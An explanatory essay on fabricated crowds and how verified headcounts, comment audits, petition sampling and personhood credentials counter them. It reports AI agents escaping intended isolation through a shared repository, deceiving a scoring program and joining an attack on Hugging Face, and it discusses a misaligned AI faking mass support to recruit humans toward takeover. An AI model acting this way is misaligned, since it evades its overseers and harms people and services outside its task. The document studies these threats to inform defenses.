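# Proof of personhood and verified headcounts as defenses against fabricated crowds

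## How a fabricated crowd wins real followers, and what an honest count must show

A fabricated crowd is support that looks as if it came from many people but did not. Its makers use fake or duplicate accounts, borrowed or bought identities, or invented numbers. Proof of personhood refers to methods of showing that an account belongs to a human being who has not already been counted. A verified headcount is one in which somebody has checked that each unit is a distinct real person. Interest in both has grown with AI systems that can write and post as thousands of different people. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) points out that such deception used to depend on human labor, which limited its scale and quality.

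People who see a fabricated crowd may join it, so a false impression of support can produce real supporters. Without this effect, the false impression would be a modest problem.

### Why numbers move people

In 1969 Stanley Milgram and two colleagues planted people who stared up at nothing. The planted people were in effect a tiny fabricated crowd, and crowds of onlookers gathered to stare with them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites the experiment alongside cases with higher stakes. Patients have turned down good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. John Kerry's early victories in the 2004 US presidential primaries helped him win later ones.

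Part of the explanation is that people hide what they think. The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when someone takes a public position that differs from the one they would take in a secret ballot. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) examined why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised almost everyone, including their own leaders. In his model, each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a public stand (reputation) against the discomfort of professing something they don't believe (integrity). The rewards of backing a side grow with the share of others who back it, so what people say in public depends on how much support they expect each side to have.

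Kuran works through several imaginary societies in which everyone publicly backs the government. In one, the tipping point is 20% expected support for the opposition. If people expect less than that, fewer speak up than expected, and support falls back to zero. If they expect more, the most discontented come forward, their numbers bring out the next most discontented, and this continues until everyone backs the opposition. In another society, the tipping point is 50% and the opposition ends up with 80%. In a third, too few people privately want change for any expectation, however high, to start a revolution.

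This process works even if the first expectation is false. In the society that tips at 20%, a false report of 30% support produces real support of more than 30%, and the forger can then withdraw the fakes. In the society that never tips, a fabricated crowd has no hidden sympathy to release. Kuran considers raising the opposition's apparent support one of a revolutionary leader's main jobs. Ayatollah Khomeini organized strikes and demonstrations to convince the Shah's supporters that the regime was finished, although in the spring of 1978 he was telling close associates that the Shah would survive.

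*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) had earlier described this dependence on others with one number per person, a threshold, which is the proportion of a group that someone would have to see join before joining too. Rioters have thresholds because the risk of arrest falls as the riot grows. Strikers have them for a similar reason, and voters partly because they dislike wasting a vote. If 60% of a crowd has joined so far, the share taking part at the next step is the share of people whose threshold is 60% or lower, and this repeats until nobody new joins. The exact spread of thresholds matters more than the average. In a crowd of 100, changing one person's threshold can decide whether everyone riots or only one person does. A forger can exploit thresholds because people respond to the number they see, even if it is false.

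Kuran's and Granovetter's joiners mostly want safety or reward. Others join because they treat the crowd as evidence. An information cascade begins when it makes sense for a person to ignore private information and copy those who chose earlier. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows that two matching choices can be enough to start one. Suppose people decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each has a private hint that is right more often than not, and each can see what earlier people did but not why. The first person follows the hint. If the second makes the same choice, the third does best to copy it whatever the third's own hint suggests, because two earlier choices outweigh one hint. The fourth learns nothing from the third's choice, so the fourth is in the same position and copies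 too, as does everyone after.

Even when hints are barely better than a coin toss, the chance that a cascade starts within the first ten people is more than 99.9%. When hints are right 70% of the time, the formula in the 1992 paper gives about a one in four chance that the crowd settles on the wrong choice. Two planted people at the head of the queue would be enough to determine the crowd's choice if nobody suspected them.

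A cascade of this kind is also fragile. It rests on very little information, so a little new public information can reverse it, whereas conformity that rests on rewards and punishments hardens the longer it lasts. An honest count can therefore correct the mistake of someone who took the crowd as evidence, but it has much less effect on someone who joined the apparently stronger side for protection, if enough real people have joined by then to make that side stronger in fact.

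### One actor, many identities

Computer scientists met the same problem in computer networks. They call it a Sybil attack when one actor poses as many participants, a term that goes back to Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*. Douceur asked how a computer can tell that two strangers on a network are really two, when it can observe only identities and not the entities behind them.

To limit fake identities, a network can require every newcomer to complete a task that uses up computing power, but an attacker with a hundred times the resources of the weakest honest machine can still pass as a hundred machines. If the tests take place one after another, the attacker can reuse the same resources and pass as any number. If newcomers instead need, say, five existing members to vouch for them, five colluding members can admit as many fakes as they like. Douceur concluded that a Sybil attack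 is always possible without a central authority to certify identities, except under conditions that no large network meets.

Douceur's proofs concern computers, but anyone who counts people at a distance faces much the same difficulty. Human effort used to serve as a rough version of the resource test, because arguing convincingly as fifty people took about fifty people's time. AI has made that test easy to pass. Douceur's result also explains why so many proposals for counting people rely on an issuer, a body that checks people and hands out credentials, which raises the question of who should trust it.

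### What AI swarms add

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe what an attacker might do with such cheap labor. The article, which has 22 authors and appeared in *Science* in January 2026, defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five capabilities:

- it keeps persistent identities and memory;
- it works toward shared objectives while varying its tone and content;
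- it adapts in real time to engagement, to cues from the platform and to people's replies;
- it needs little human oversight;
- it can operate across platforms.

Older botnets mostly repeated themselves, and investigators caught them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike. Agents that each have their own slang, history and posting rhythm are harder to catch this way, so the article's proposals for platforms include detectors that run continuously.

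Such a swarm produces what the article calls "synthetic consensus". It plants a claim in communities that have little to do with one another and adds likes, so that people in each community see what looks like independent agreement from all sides. Agreement among a hundred people is strong evidence only if they judged the claim separately. Readers who cannot tell that a hundred accounts are repeating a single judgment will give it far too much weight.

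Schroeder and colleagues are fairly careful to separate what has happened from what they forecast. The documented cases are laboratory experiments in which language models shifted deep-seated beliefs, deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and simple botnets that repeat messages to simulate agreement. The forecasts include a single adversary running thousands of AI personas, millions of small experiments on wording, and a persuasive consensus across political divides. They present the harms to democracy as conditional, and expect platform design and public skepticism to affect how far those harms go.

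Their main historical example is a reason for caution. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, which had close links to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that impersonated Americans. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) matched surveys of 1,496 US users with the posts in their feeds. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposures. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed carried about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans, who needed little persuading, received about nine times as many posts from the Russian accounts as Democrats or independents did. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

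Schroeder and colleagues accept the finding and read it as a sign of the limits of human-run operations in cost, pace and the ability to learn from mistakes, which AI could now remove. That may be right, but it is an inference. The Russian posts also reached the wrong people and were far outnumbered by ordinary political news, and posting more and better text would not obviously fix either problem. Eady and colleagues studied one platform and tracked what people thought and how they voted. They did not measure whether the accounts changed anyone's idea of how many others agreed, which is the central question for a fabricated crowd.

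Evidence on another part of the forecast arrived within months. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared software repository, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The agents that took on assignments often delegated parts to others. About 700 agents later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

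So large numbers of agents can divide up work toward a common goal without a person directing them. The incident doesn't show whether they can persuade people, because the agents wrote to one another and aimed their deception at an automated scoring program. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, warns that a misbehaving agent may be able to recruit other agents simply by asking for help, but people are presumably harder to recruit.

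### An AI that appears to be winning

The most serious case is a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. It might make itself look dominant, or as if millions of people already backed it, so that opportunists join what they believe is the winning side.

In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that advanced AIs could overpower humanity, leaving people dead, enslaved or forcibly contained, as opposed to subtly manipulated. An AI that powerful would have little use for a fake following. A weaker AI would have more use for one, because it would still need people to run its machines, sign its orders or stay out of its way.

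An opportunist has to believe that the AI will win and that it will reward those who helped. Some people might readily believe in the reward, for example if they live under a government they expect nothing from. A crowd makes the AI's victory seem more likely. If a million others seem to have joined, joining looks safer and holding out looks more dangerous, though the crowd is no evidence that the AI keeps its promises.

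The AI might not need many recruits, either. In Kuran's model, a lieutenant in the capital weighs more than a peasant in a remote village, and a few hundred well-placed engineers and officers could matter more than a million sympathizers. A headcount would not show this difference because it weighs everyone equally.

*Tales of takeover in CCF world*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes in passing that if AIs could vote, it would be too easy to start up 100 million of them to win a close election. Those AIs would be voting openly, but AIs that can pass for people could also swing any petition or online poll that does not check whether participants are human. The takeover scenario remains conjecture, and Kuran's society that never tips is a reason to think it could fail. If hardly anyone secretly wants to side with the AI, an apparent majority may not win people over.

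### What a count has to show

Suppose a campaign announces that two million citizens of some country want an AI system to run its ministries. To back that up, a count may have to show five things:

1. The supporters exist. A program may have written all two million names.
2. Each person counts once. Forty thousand enthusiasts with fifty accounts apiece also make two million.
3. They belong to the relevant population, here the country's citizens. Real people elsewhere do not help the claim.
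4. They hold the view freely, without payment, threat or fear of standing out.
5. They represent the rest, if the campaign wants to speak for people who never signed.

Which of these matter depends on the claim. The claim that two million citizens want something can be true whatever the other citizens think. The claim that the country wants it also depends on the views of those others, and two million volunteers in a country of fifty million are poor evidence for it, because people who sign things differ from people who don't.

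Proof of personhood establishes only whether supporters exist and whether each is counted once. Adler and colleagues propose a digital personhood credential that shows its holder is a person and discloses nothing else. Each issuer gives a person at most one. An issuer could restrict the credential to holders of a national tax number, for example, and it would then also show that its holder belongs to that group, but only because of the issuer's entry rule. No such credential shows what its holder believes or why.

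Free consent is probably the hardest of the five to establish. Four years before the Iranian revolution, the Shah founded a new party, and most politically significant Iranians rushed to join. They were real people and Iranian, and a membership roll could have listed each of them once. But Kuran reports that many privately resented having to join, so even a perfect headcount would have overstated loyalty to the party.

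Anyone checking whether a crowd is real can err by accepting a fake one or by dismissing a real one. There are many historical examples of the second error. In June 1978 the Shah still thought the demonstrators were a fanatical fringe. Three days before the Russian monarchy fell, the British ambassador cabled home from the capital: "Some disorders occurred to-day, but nothing serious".

Online, the two errors, accepting a fake crowd and dismissing a real one, make each other more likely. Genuine movements often arrive in bursts and can look coordinated, and Schroeder and colleagues warn that people may be mistaken for bots, or accused of being bots by opponents who know they are real. Some operators may even welcome exposure, since a public that has caught one fake crowd will doubt the next real one. A stricter check does not solve this, because it also excludes supporters who lack identity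 documents and dissidents who can speak safely only under a false name. A ministry deciding whether to obey an AI that claims a popular mandate still has good reason to be strict, but if it is deciding whether it can ignore a protest, strictness is more dangerous than leniency.

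## Checking comments and signatures that have already arrived

Officials usually meet a doubtful crowd as a pile of messages, such as comments on a proposed rule, emails to a board or signatures on a petition. A system that gave each signer one credential would check people on the way in. Without one, whoever receives the pile has to work backwards, and it makes sense to start with what is cheap:

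1. Find out what the published number counts.
2. Search the whole file for duplicates and shared templates.
3. Contact a random sample of the people named.
4. Report what the check found and how uncertain it is, even if that falls short of a verdict.

### What the published number counts

US federal agencies must let the public comment before they issue most rules, and they keep the comments on each rule in a file called a docket. More than 200 agencies use regulations.gov, a website that the General Services Administration (GSA) runs. Dockets there rarely reach 100,000 comments (Marcum and Paine, 2026, *How Many Comments is a Lot?*), so one that does tends to make the news.

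In July 2026 the *New York Times* and other outlets reported that a White House Office of Management and Budget plan to rewrite the rules for federal grants had drawn about 500,000 comments. The American Institute of Physics put the total at 496,769, with just over 50,000 public so far.

*No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) explains that the official total included numbers that commenters entered themselves. Anyone who attached a file to a comment had to say whether the file held comments from more than one person or entity. Those who ticked "yes" could enter any number from 1 to 999,999, and the website added it to the total. On July 16, Marcum and Haddad tried this on a Bureau of Land Management docket about wilderness, which had 310 comments. They sent one comment and entered 999,999, and the next day the total was over a million.

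The website disclosed the method, but a reader had to click "more details", then the frequently asked questions, and then find the right one. Marcum and Haddad knew about it only because somebody had told them, and they didn't blame reporters for getting it wrong.

Their own estimate was also wrong. They compared how fast OMB was receiving comments with how fast it was posting them, and judged that the true total was probably close to the number already posted. By October OMB had posted 164,654 comments, about three times their estimate and about a third of the press figure.

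In a follow-up, *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (2026), Marcum and Haddad used archived copies of the website's code to find out when GSA made the fix. GSA removed the question from the form on September 4, 2026. On September 10 it relabeled the total as the number of submissions received, "including unpublished". It did not correct the old totals, which were still on the site in late October.

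| Docket | Received | Posted | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB, federal grants | 496,606 | 164,654 | Numbers entered in the form field |
| Bureau of Land Management, wilderness | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | The test entry of 999,999, and about 33,000 more that it doesn't explain |
| Federal Aviation Administration, maintenance order for one Airbus Canada model | 656,575 | 4 | Unproven, probably the form field |
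| Copyright Office, royalty payments | 91,510 | 0 | Unproven, probably the form field |
| Environmental Protection Agency, protected waters | 121,798 | 2,095 | The agency posts one letter to stand for thousands of identical ones |

Marcum and Haddad found the aviation and copyright dockets in a random sample of 300 proposed rules whose comment periods had closed between January 2025 and early September 2026. The two numbers nearly matched in most of the sample. The Environmental Protection Agency's docket stayed open until October, after the repair, and its gap has an innocent explanation. A large gap is therefore only a reason to ask the agency how it posts comments.

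The form field also had an honest use, letting a union or charity deliver thousands of members' letters in one file. A reader who had audited every attachment claiming more than 99 comments between 2005 and 2020 replied under the July post that none of the inflated numbers came from legitimate organizations, which have reputations to protect. The reader expected that without the field, groups would send their members to the website one by one, making more work for officials and burying the useful comments. The reader proposed instead that officials accept bulk files only from organizations that give a tax number. That would identify who vouches for the list, but somebody would still have to check the people on it.

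### Duplicates and templates

If the number is a count of messages, the checker next needs to find out how many independent senders they came from. A computer can easily compare every message in a file with every other, so the checker doesn't need to sample at this stage. The checker sets aside names and addresses, groups messages whose remaining text is identical or nearly so, and then looks at when each group arrived and which fields its senders left blank.

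Shared wording is weak evidence of fakery by itself. Campaign groups routinely hand out ready-made letters, and a person who signs one has still expressed a view. In March 2026 the US Department of Labor proposed a rule that would make it easier for 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many US employers offer, to include private equity and other alternative investments. The proposal received more than 47,000 comments. *U.S. DOL's 401(k) Rule Analysis of Public Comments* (2026), by Gibson Dunn, a law firm that favors the rule, classed about 43,000 of them as form letters, roughly 31,000 against the rule and 12,000 for it. Discarding every form letter would remove most of the comments on both sides.

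But in August 2026, Bloomberg reported other peculiarities in the 12,000 supporting letters. According to The New Republic's *Top Trump Priority Sees Wave of Support. There’s Just One Catch*, they followed five templates, down to the same punctuation and line breaks, and gave no email address, city, state or signature. The Daily Beast adds that they arrived in almost equal daily numbers from April 29 to May 5 and then stopped. The opposing comments came in over nine weeks, and nearly all included contact details. The New Republic also says the opposing comments differed in language, which is hard to reconcile with Gibson Dunn's finding that the largest single set of form letters was on that side.

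Bloomberg then tried to reach some of the supporters, many of whom had names unusual enough to trace in public records. One comment from May used the name of Danna Oderman, who had died the previous December. Another used the name of Lyngrid Rawlings, who died in 2024. Karl Giberson, a retired professor, said the comment under his name did not reflect his views "at all".

A steady daily quota suggests a single sender working through a list. That alone would not be fraud, since a firm may send letters for people who have agreed to it. The dead commenters and the denials show that some people on the list had not agreed, but it is still unclear how many. The reporters chose people they could trace, so nobody can extrapolate from their denials to the full 12,000, and a proper random check would be slow without email addresses.

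Before August, the batch passed as ordinary support. On June 3, Axios' *Trump rule for private equity in 401(k)s gets 40k comments* (2026) reported that thousands of the favorable comments mentioned "democratization", a theme of one of the five templates. Gibson Dunn's June 22 tally also included the 12,000.

Lawmakers wrote to the Justice Department on September 18 demanding a criminal investigation (the date is from the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *Labor Oversight Letters*). The Paypers' *401(k) rule comments draw congressional probe call* reports that the lawmakers also wrote to the FBI, and that Bloomberg had found no similar pattern among the opposing comments.

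The Labor Department replied that it looks at the substance of a comment, not at who sent it or how many people made the same point. The law allows this because, as Marcum and Paine note, the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider volume. Ignoring volume is also a reasonable defense against fabricated crowds, although it means that the number of letters on the other side, 31,000, carries no weight either. The final rule reached the White House for review on November 5, according to HedgeCo.Net's *The Labor Department’s Final Rule on Private Assets in 401(k) Plans* (2026).

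The largest known case is older. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. The New York Attorney General investigated and concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, an Associated Press report on the findings, breaks the total down:

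- More than 8.5 million came from a campaign for repeal on which Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million. That is about 50 cents a comment.
- More than 7.7 million, against repeal, came from one 19-year-old in California.
- More than 1.6 million, also against repeal, came from a source that the investigators could not identify.

Fake comments on both sides thus outnumbered all others by more than four to one. According to internal documents the investigators obtained, the industry campaign was meant to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

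Lead generators, companies that collect and sell people's contact details, did most of the work. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign* describes how one small advertising firm did it. The firm said its ads had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to have comments filed in their names, but none of them had agreed. It had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from a stolen database posted online in 2016 and reused most of the rest from an earlier FCC campaign. Three other companies agreed to pay more than $4.4 million in penalties and repayments. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud.

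Because the names and addresses belonged to real people, comparing the comments with a phone book or a voter roll would not have revealed a problem. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* suggests that agencies ask commenters for a ZIP code. That check has the same weakness, because anyone who buys or steals a mailing list gets the ZIP codes with it.

Searching for repeated text is also becoming less effective. All five templates in the Labor Department case were easy to spot because only the names changed, but companies already sell software that produces custom letters instead of form letters. A careful operator can also stagger the arrival times and fill in the missing contact details. The remaining check is to ask the people named whether they sent the comments.

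### Asking the people named

The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for some 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, tried checking comments it had already received. In June 2025 its board considered rules to shift sales from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones, partly through fees. The district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, although an item on the board's agenda usually draws fewer than ten comments. The board rejected the rules 7-5.

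The main investigation, the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments*, traced the emails to CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules.

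Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the agency's staff had noticed oddities in the emails. One thanked the agency's own executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency had written. Several came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names, which could be innocent, since a mailing platform might well send from its own address on behalf of people who had agreed. Staff looked at language patterns and metadata and contacted 172 of the people named. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent their emails and three knew nothing about them.

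Three denials out of five is 60%, but five replies can't support a figure that precise. Let *p* be the share of all the emails whose supposed senders would disown them. The chance of getting three or more denials from five randomly chosen people is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

The chance of three or more denials is 2.5% when *p* is 14.7%, and lower for any smaller *p*. The chance of three or fewer is also 2.5% when *p* is 94.7%. The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 15% to 95%, or about 3,000 to 19,000 out of 20,000 emails.

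Even this range is too narrow, because it treats the five as a random draw from all the senders, and 167 people did not answer. The share of denials among the 172 would be under 2% if everyone who stayed silent had really written, and 99% if none of them had. The replies could be biased in either direction. Someone whose name a stranger has used may be angry enough to reply, while a real sender may see no point, or may take a message from a government cybersecurity team for a scam. But if a forger attached a dead email address to a name, the agency's question never reached anyone who could deny the message.

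CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, contacted the newspaper after publication and denied that AI had written the letters. Clevinger had earlier described outreach to more than half a million people in the company's database, which would mean that about one in 25 took part. Clevinger cited confidentiality agreements and would not say how the company had identified them or generated the comments. Clevinger suggested that the people behind the three denials might have forgotten.

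That is self-serving but not absurd, since sending a ready-made email takes a few seconds. If one in five genuine senders forgets, three or more of five people would deny sending theirs about 6% of the time, even if every email were real. If two in five forget, the figure rises to 32%. A checker can reduce the problem by asking within days and showing people the message. The checker could also put the same question to people who certainly took part, such as the 250 or so who joined the board's meeting, and see how many remember it.

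Clevinger's denial about AI matters less than whether the people named on the letters chose to send them. A letter sent under a stranger's name is fabricated support even if a person wrote it by hand, while a letter that a resident drafted with a chatbot and chose to send is real support. California's Senate Bill 1159, as introduced in February 2026, would let public agencies ignore AI-generated comments. Depending on how agencies apply it, the bill could exclude the resident's letter without stopping handwritten letters sent under other people's names.

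A better check would need more replies and, above all, a higher reply rate. About 100 replies from a true random sample would narrow the uncertainty to 10 percentage points either way. At South Coast's reply rate of 3%, that would take some 3,300 emails, and the agency still would not know how the 97% who did not reply differ from those who did. The agency would do better to pick 120 names at random and pursue each by phone, by letter and in person until 100 have answered. The 20 who had not answered could then shift the result by at most 17 percentage points.

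Even a few denials are very informative when the batch is small. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a campaign used a similar platform, Speak4, to send regulators dozens of emails against air-quality rules. Ten people told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that they had not sent the emails in their names. Ten out of dozens is a serious share even if all the other emails were genuine, whereas three out of more than 20,000 may or may not indicate a wider problem.

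### Saying how much the check established

The South Coast agency correctly said that it had received too few replies to draw a definitive conclusion about the batch. Mary Nichols, a former chair of the California Air Resources Board, was less careful. She wrote in the Los Angeles Times that a majority of respondents had disowned their comments, which was true, but only five people had responded. She then called the whole batch a "flood of fake comments".

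Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, an early reprint of the newspaper's investigation, came out before the company's denial. Nobody has established either claim in its headline, that AI wrote the comments or that they decided the vote. Insiders at the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board, and a single changed vote would have produced a tie. But in the weeks before the meeting, a federal prosecutor had threatened to go to court to challenge any penalties on gas appliances. Klink says almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and many opponents who came to the meeting were worried about the cost.

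A fair summary of the South Coast check would say that of the 172 people contacted, two confirmed their emails, three denied them and 167 didn't respond. It would add that some of the emails were probably unauthorized and that the share could be small or very large. This would frustrate anyone who wants to overturn the vote, but the campaign would find it harder to dismiss than a claim of 20,000 forgeries based on three denials. If most of the emails turned out to be real, a critic who made that claim would have wrongly dismissed thousands of residents' emails as fake.

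### How election officials check petitions

Officials who verify petitions have a large advantage over the South Coast agency because they can compare each signature with an official record and don't need anyone to reply.

In California, a proposed state law needed 546,651 valid signatures to reach the ballot in the 2024 and 2026 election cycles. Campaigns hand in more than that because some signers aren't registered or give the wrong address. If the raw total is high enough, each county draws a random sample of 3% of its signatures, or 500 if that is more, and checks them against its voter records. The state then uses the results to project the total number of valid signatures. Under the California Elections Code, a petition fails if the projection is below 95% of the requirement and qualifies if it is above 110%. If the projection falls between those limits, counties have to check every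 signature.

For a requirement of 546,651, the middle band runs from about 519,000 to 601,000. A 2014 proposal to split California into six states needed 807,615 valid signatures. Its backers submitted about 1.14 million, but the sample projected that only about 753,000 were valid. That was 93% of the requirement, which is below the lower limit, so the proposal failed without a full check.

For most defects, a 3% sample is very accurate. If a petition has 700,000 signatures and the counties sample 21,000 and find 80% valid, the projection is 560,000 valid signatures, and chance alone would rarely move it by more than 4,000. Each invalid signature in the sample represents about 33 in the whole petition.

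Duplicates are much harder to catch, because a sample reveals that someone signed twice only if it includes both signatures. In a 3% sample, the chance of that is 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.0009, so each pair found represents on average 1 ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,100, pairs in the petition. California's formula deducts about that many signatures for each pair found. Rejecting the extra signature lowers the projection by 33, and officials then subtract a further 33.3 × 32.3, or about 1,078.

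In the example, 40 duplicate pairs among the 21,000 sampled signatures would cut the projection from 560,000 to about 516,000. A defect in 0.2% of the sample would move the petition from the middle band to outright failure. The 40 pairs are strong evidence of tens of thousands of repeat signatures in the full petition, though the penalty can look outrageous to a campaign.

A single pair is much weaker evidence. It is statistically compatible with anything from about 30 to 6,200 pairs in the petition, so the best estimate of 1,100 has a huge margin of error. This is a good reason to have a middle band in which officials count every signature. The multiplication also assumes that repeat signers sign only twice. Fifty copies of one name contain 1,225 possible pairs, so a 3% sample would catch about one pair on average. The formula would then deduct about 1,100 signatures when only 49 were extras.

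Small samples are almost useless for finding duplicates. If the South Coast agency had looked for repeated names only among the 172 people it contacted, it would have had less than a one in 10,000 chance of catching any given pair of duplicates. When comments are digital, a computer can search the entire file, so there is no need to rely on a sample.

The European Union relies on national governments to check signatures. The European Commission must respond to a European Citizens' Initiative if a million EU citizens sign it, including a minimum number from each of at least seven countries. After collection closes, the organizers send each signature to the authorities in the signer's country, who have three months to verify the signatures and may use random samples.

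One recent initiative, Stop Destroying Videogames, asked for a law to keep games playable after their publishers stop supporting them. It closed on July 31, 2025 with about 1.45 million signatures. National authorities accepted about 1.29 million of them, or 89%. The organizers delivered the verified total to the Commission in late January 2026, almost six months later. A rejected signature may still come from a real supporter, because a mistyped address or document number can be enough to disqualify it. The organizers had expected such losses, and they urged people to keep signing after the count passed a million in early July. At an 11% rejection rate, an initiative needs about 1.12 million signatures to get a million valid ones.

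## Giving each person one credential

An organizer who checks people before they sign can avoid most of the wait that Stop Destroying Videogames faced. If everyone already holds one credential when a petition or poll opens, the organizer only has to count the different credentials used.

Adler and colleagues introduced the term "personhood credential" in August 2024, but the idea was older. Cryptographers had proposed anonymous credentials in the 1980s, and blockchain developers had started projects under the name "proof of personhood". Many of those projects aim to register every human on Earth exactly once, sometimes by scanning their bodies. The 32 authors wanted a broader term because a credential from one state's tax office could also be useful.

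They set two requirements. First, an issuer must give each person only one credential, and must let it expire or recheck the holder from time to time so that stolen and transferred credentials do not pile up. Second, the holder must be able to use a different pseudonym with each service, and nobody, including the issuer, should be able to link the pseudonyms.

The design assumes that AI cannot pass as a person offline or break strong cryptography. The offline step can happen before enrollment. A passport is enough, because its holder must have gone through in-person steps to get it. The cryptography relies on mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that nobody knew how to solve quickly when the paper was written. Neither assumption covers selfies or video calls, which the paper already considered too easy for AI to fake.

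Turning up in person shows that someone exists, but not whether they have already received a credential. Issuers have four main ways to check for duplicates: government records, biometrics, vouching, and gatherings or tests that everyone attends at the same time.

### Government records

Most governments keep lists on which each person should appear only once, such as registers of births or tax numbers. An issuer can give one credential per entry and mark the entry as used. It does not need to record which credential went to which entry, so it can refuse a second application without being able to trace the first credential.

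A private issuer can build on government documents in the same way. Many passports contain a chip with data that the issuing state has signed, and software can check the signature. But an online checker of US identity cards often has only a photo or video to examine.

A cheat needs a second genuine document to enroll twice. A corrupt official might supply one, or a dead relative's papers might pass. A dual national could use two passports if the credential issuer accepts both countries. These methods are hard to repeat ten thousand times unless the cheat controls the registry.

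Documents from different countries are also hard to compare. People move, and renewed documents carry new numbers, so an issuer that tries to match documents will both admit duplicates and reject honest applicants. World makes this argument in its white paper, which WorldDAO has republished, and has an obvious interest in it because the company offers iris scans instead. The argument is still sound for any issuer that wants to cover every country, but it matters much less to an issuer in a single country with one good register.

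Someone with a readable passport might enroll in a few minutes, but Adler and colleagues report that about 850 million people, roughly one in ten, have no official identity documents.

Building the system takes years. EU law required every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by December 24, 2026. The wallet is an app that stores official documents and proves facts about its holder. In October, El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026) reported that only Italy, Greece and Denmark expected to be ready. Six countries had a test version, 17 were still developing their wallets, and Bulgaria admitted it would be late. On December 2, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) cited a Latvian official's view that practically no country would meet the deadline.

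That was slightly too pessimistic, because Italy had opened its wallet to the public days earlier, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics benchmarks and national ID rollouts show where investment matters*. But Czechia expects to have its wallet only by the end of 2027. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties* reported that in November the European Commission's register did not yet list any national wallet as certified.

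The number of wallets would not equal the number of people. Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) explains that businesses can hold wallets too, and that a country may recognize several providers. To count people, an organizer would have to use the wallet to identify each natural person and then remove duplicates.

### Iris scans

An issuer can also compare people's biometrics to check whether someone has already enrolled. John Daugman's *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity* describes how India did this when it enrolled its 1.4 billion people in a national identity program. The program compared each new person with everyone already enrolled, because a second identity could bring a second set of subsidies.

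World, formerly Worldcoin, is a private attempt to do the same for the whole planet, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A person visits an Orb, a spherical camera that scans the irises, and software turns the image into an iris code, a long string of ones and zeros. Biometric Update's *World ID, Dock deconstruct decentralized identity model for age of bots* explains that the system splits the code among several computers, which jointly check whether it matches an earlier one. If it don't match, the person gets a World ID. Biometric Update reported that the computers could make 50 million comparisons a second in 2025. At that rate, a search through 18 million people would take less than half a second.

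Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman-Backed World Turns 3* reports that the Orbs had verified about 18 million people by July 2026, three years after the launch, and that World had 39 million users. Readers of a count based on World ID need to know which group it drew on. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) describes three levels of verification: a selfie, a government document and an Orb scan. Each company that uses World ID chooses the level it requires. World itself offers only the Orb scan as proof that someone is a unique person, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026), so a poll that accepted selfies would not produce a verified headcount.

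Until April 2026, a World ID was stored on one device. Version 4.0 replaced this with an account that works on several devices, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. Salmon (2026), in *World launches upgraded ID for apps, AI & business*, adds that holders can now recover a lost account and replace its secret keys. Recovery affects the limit of one credential per person, because when people lose their phones, an issuer must either leave them without a credential or give them a second one. If the issuer kept no information about them, it can't tell which old credential to cancel.

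Someone who wants a second World ID might try to fool the Orb, and according to WorldDAO's copy of the white paper, much depends on the sensor catching such attempts. The Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University warns that attackers could instead tamper with the Orbs or acquire World IDs from other people.

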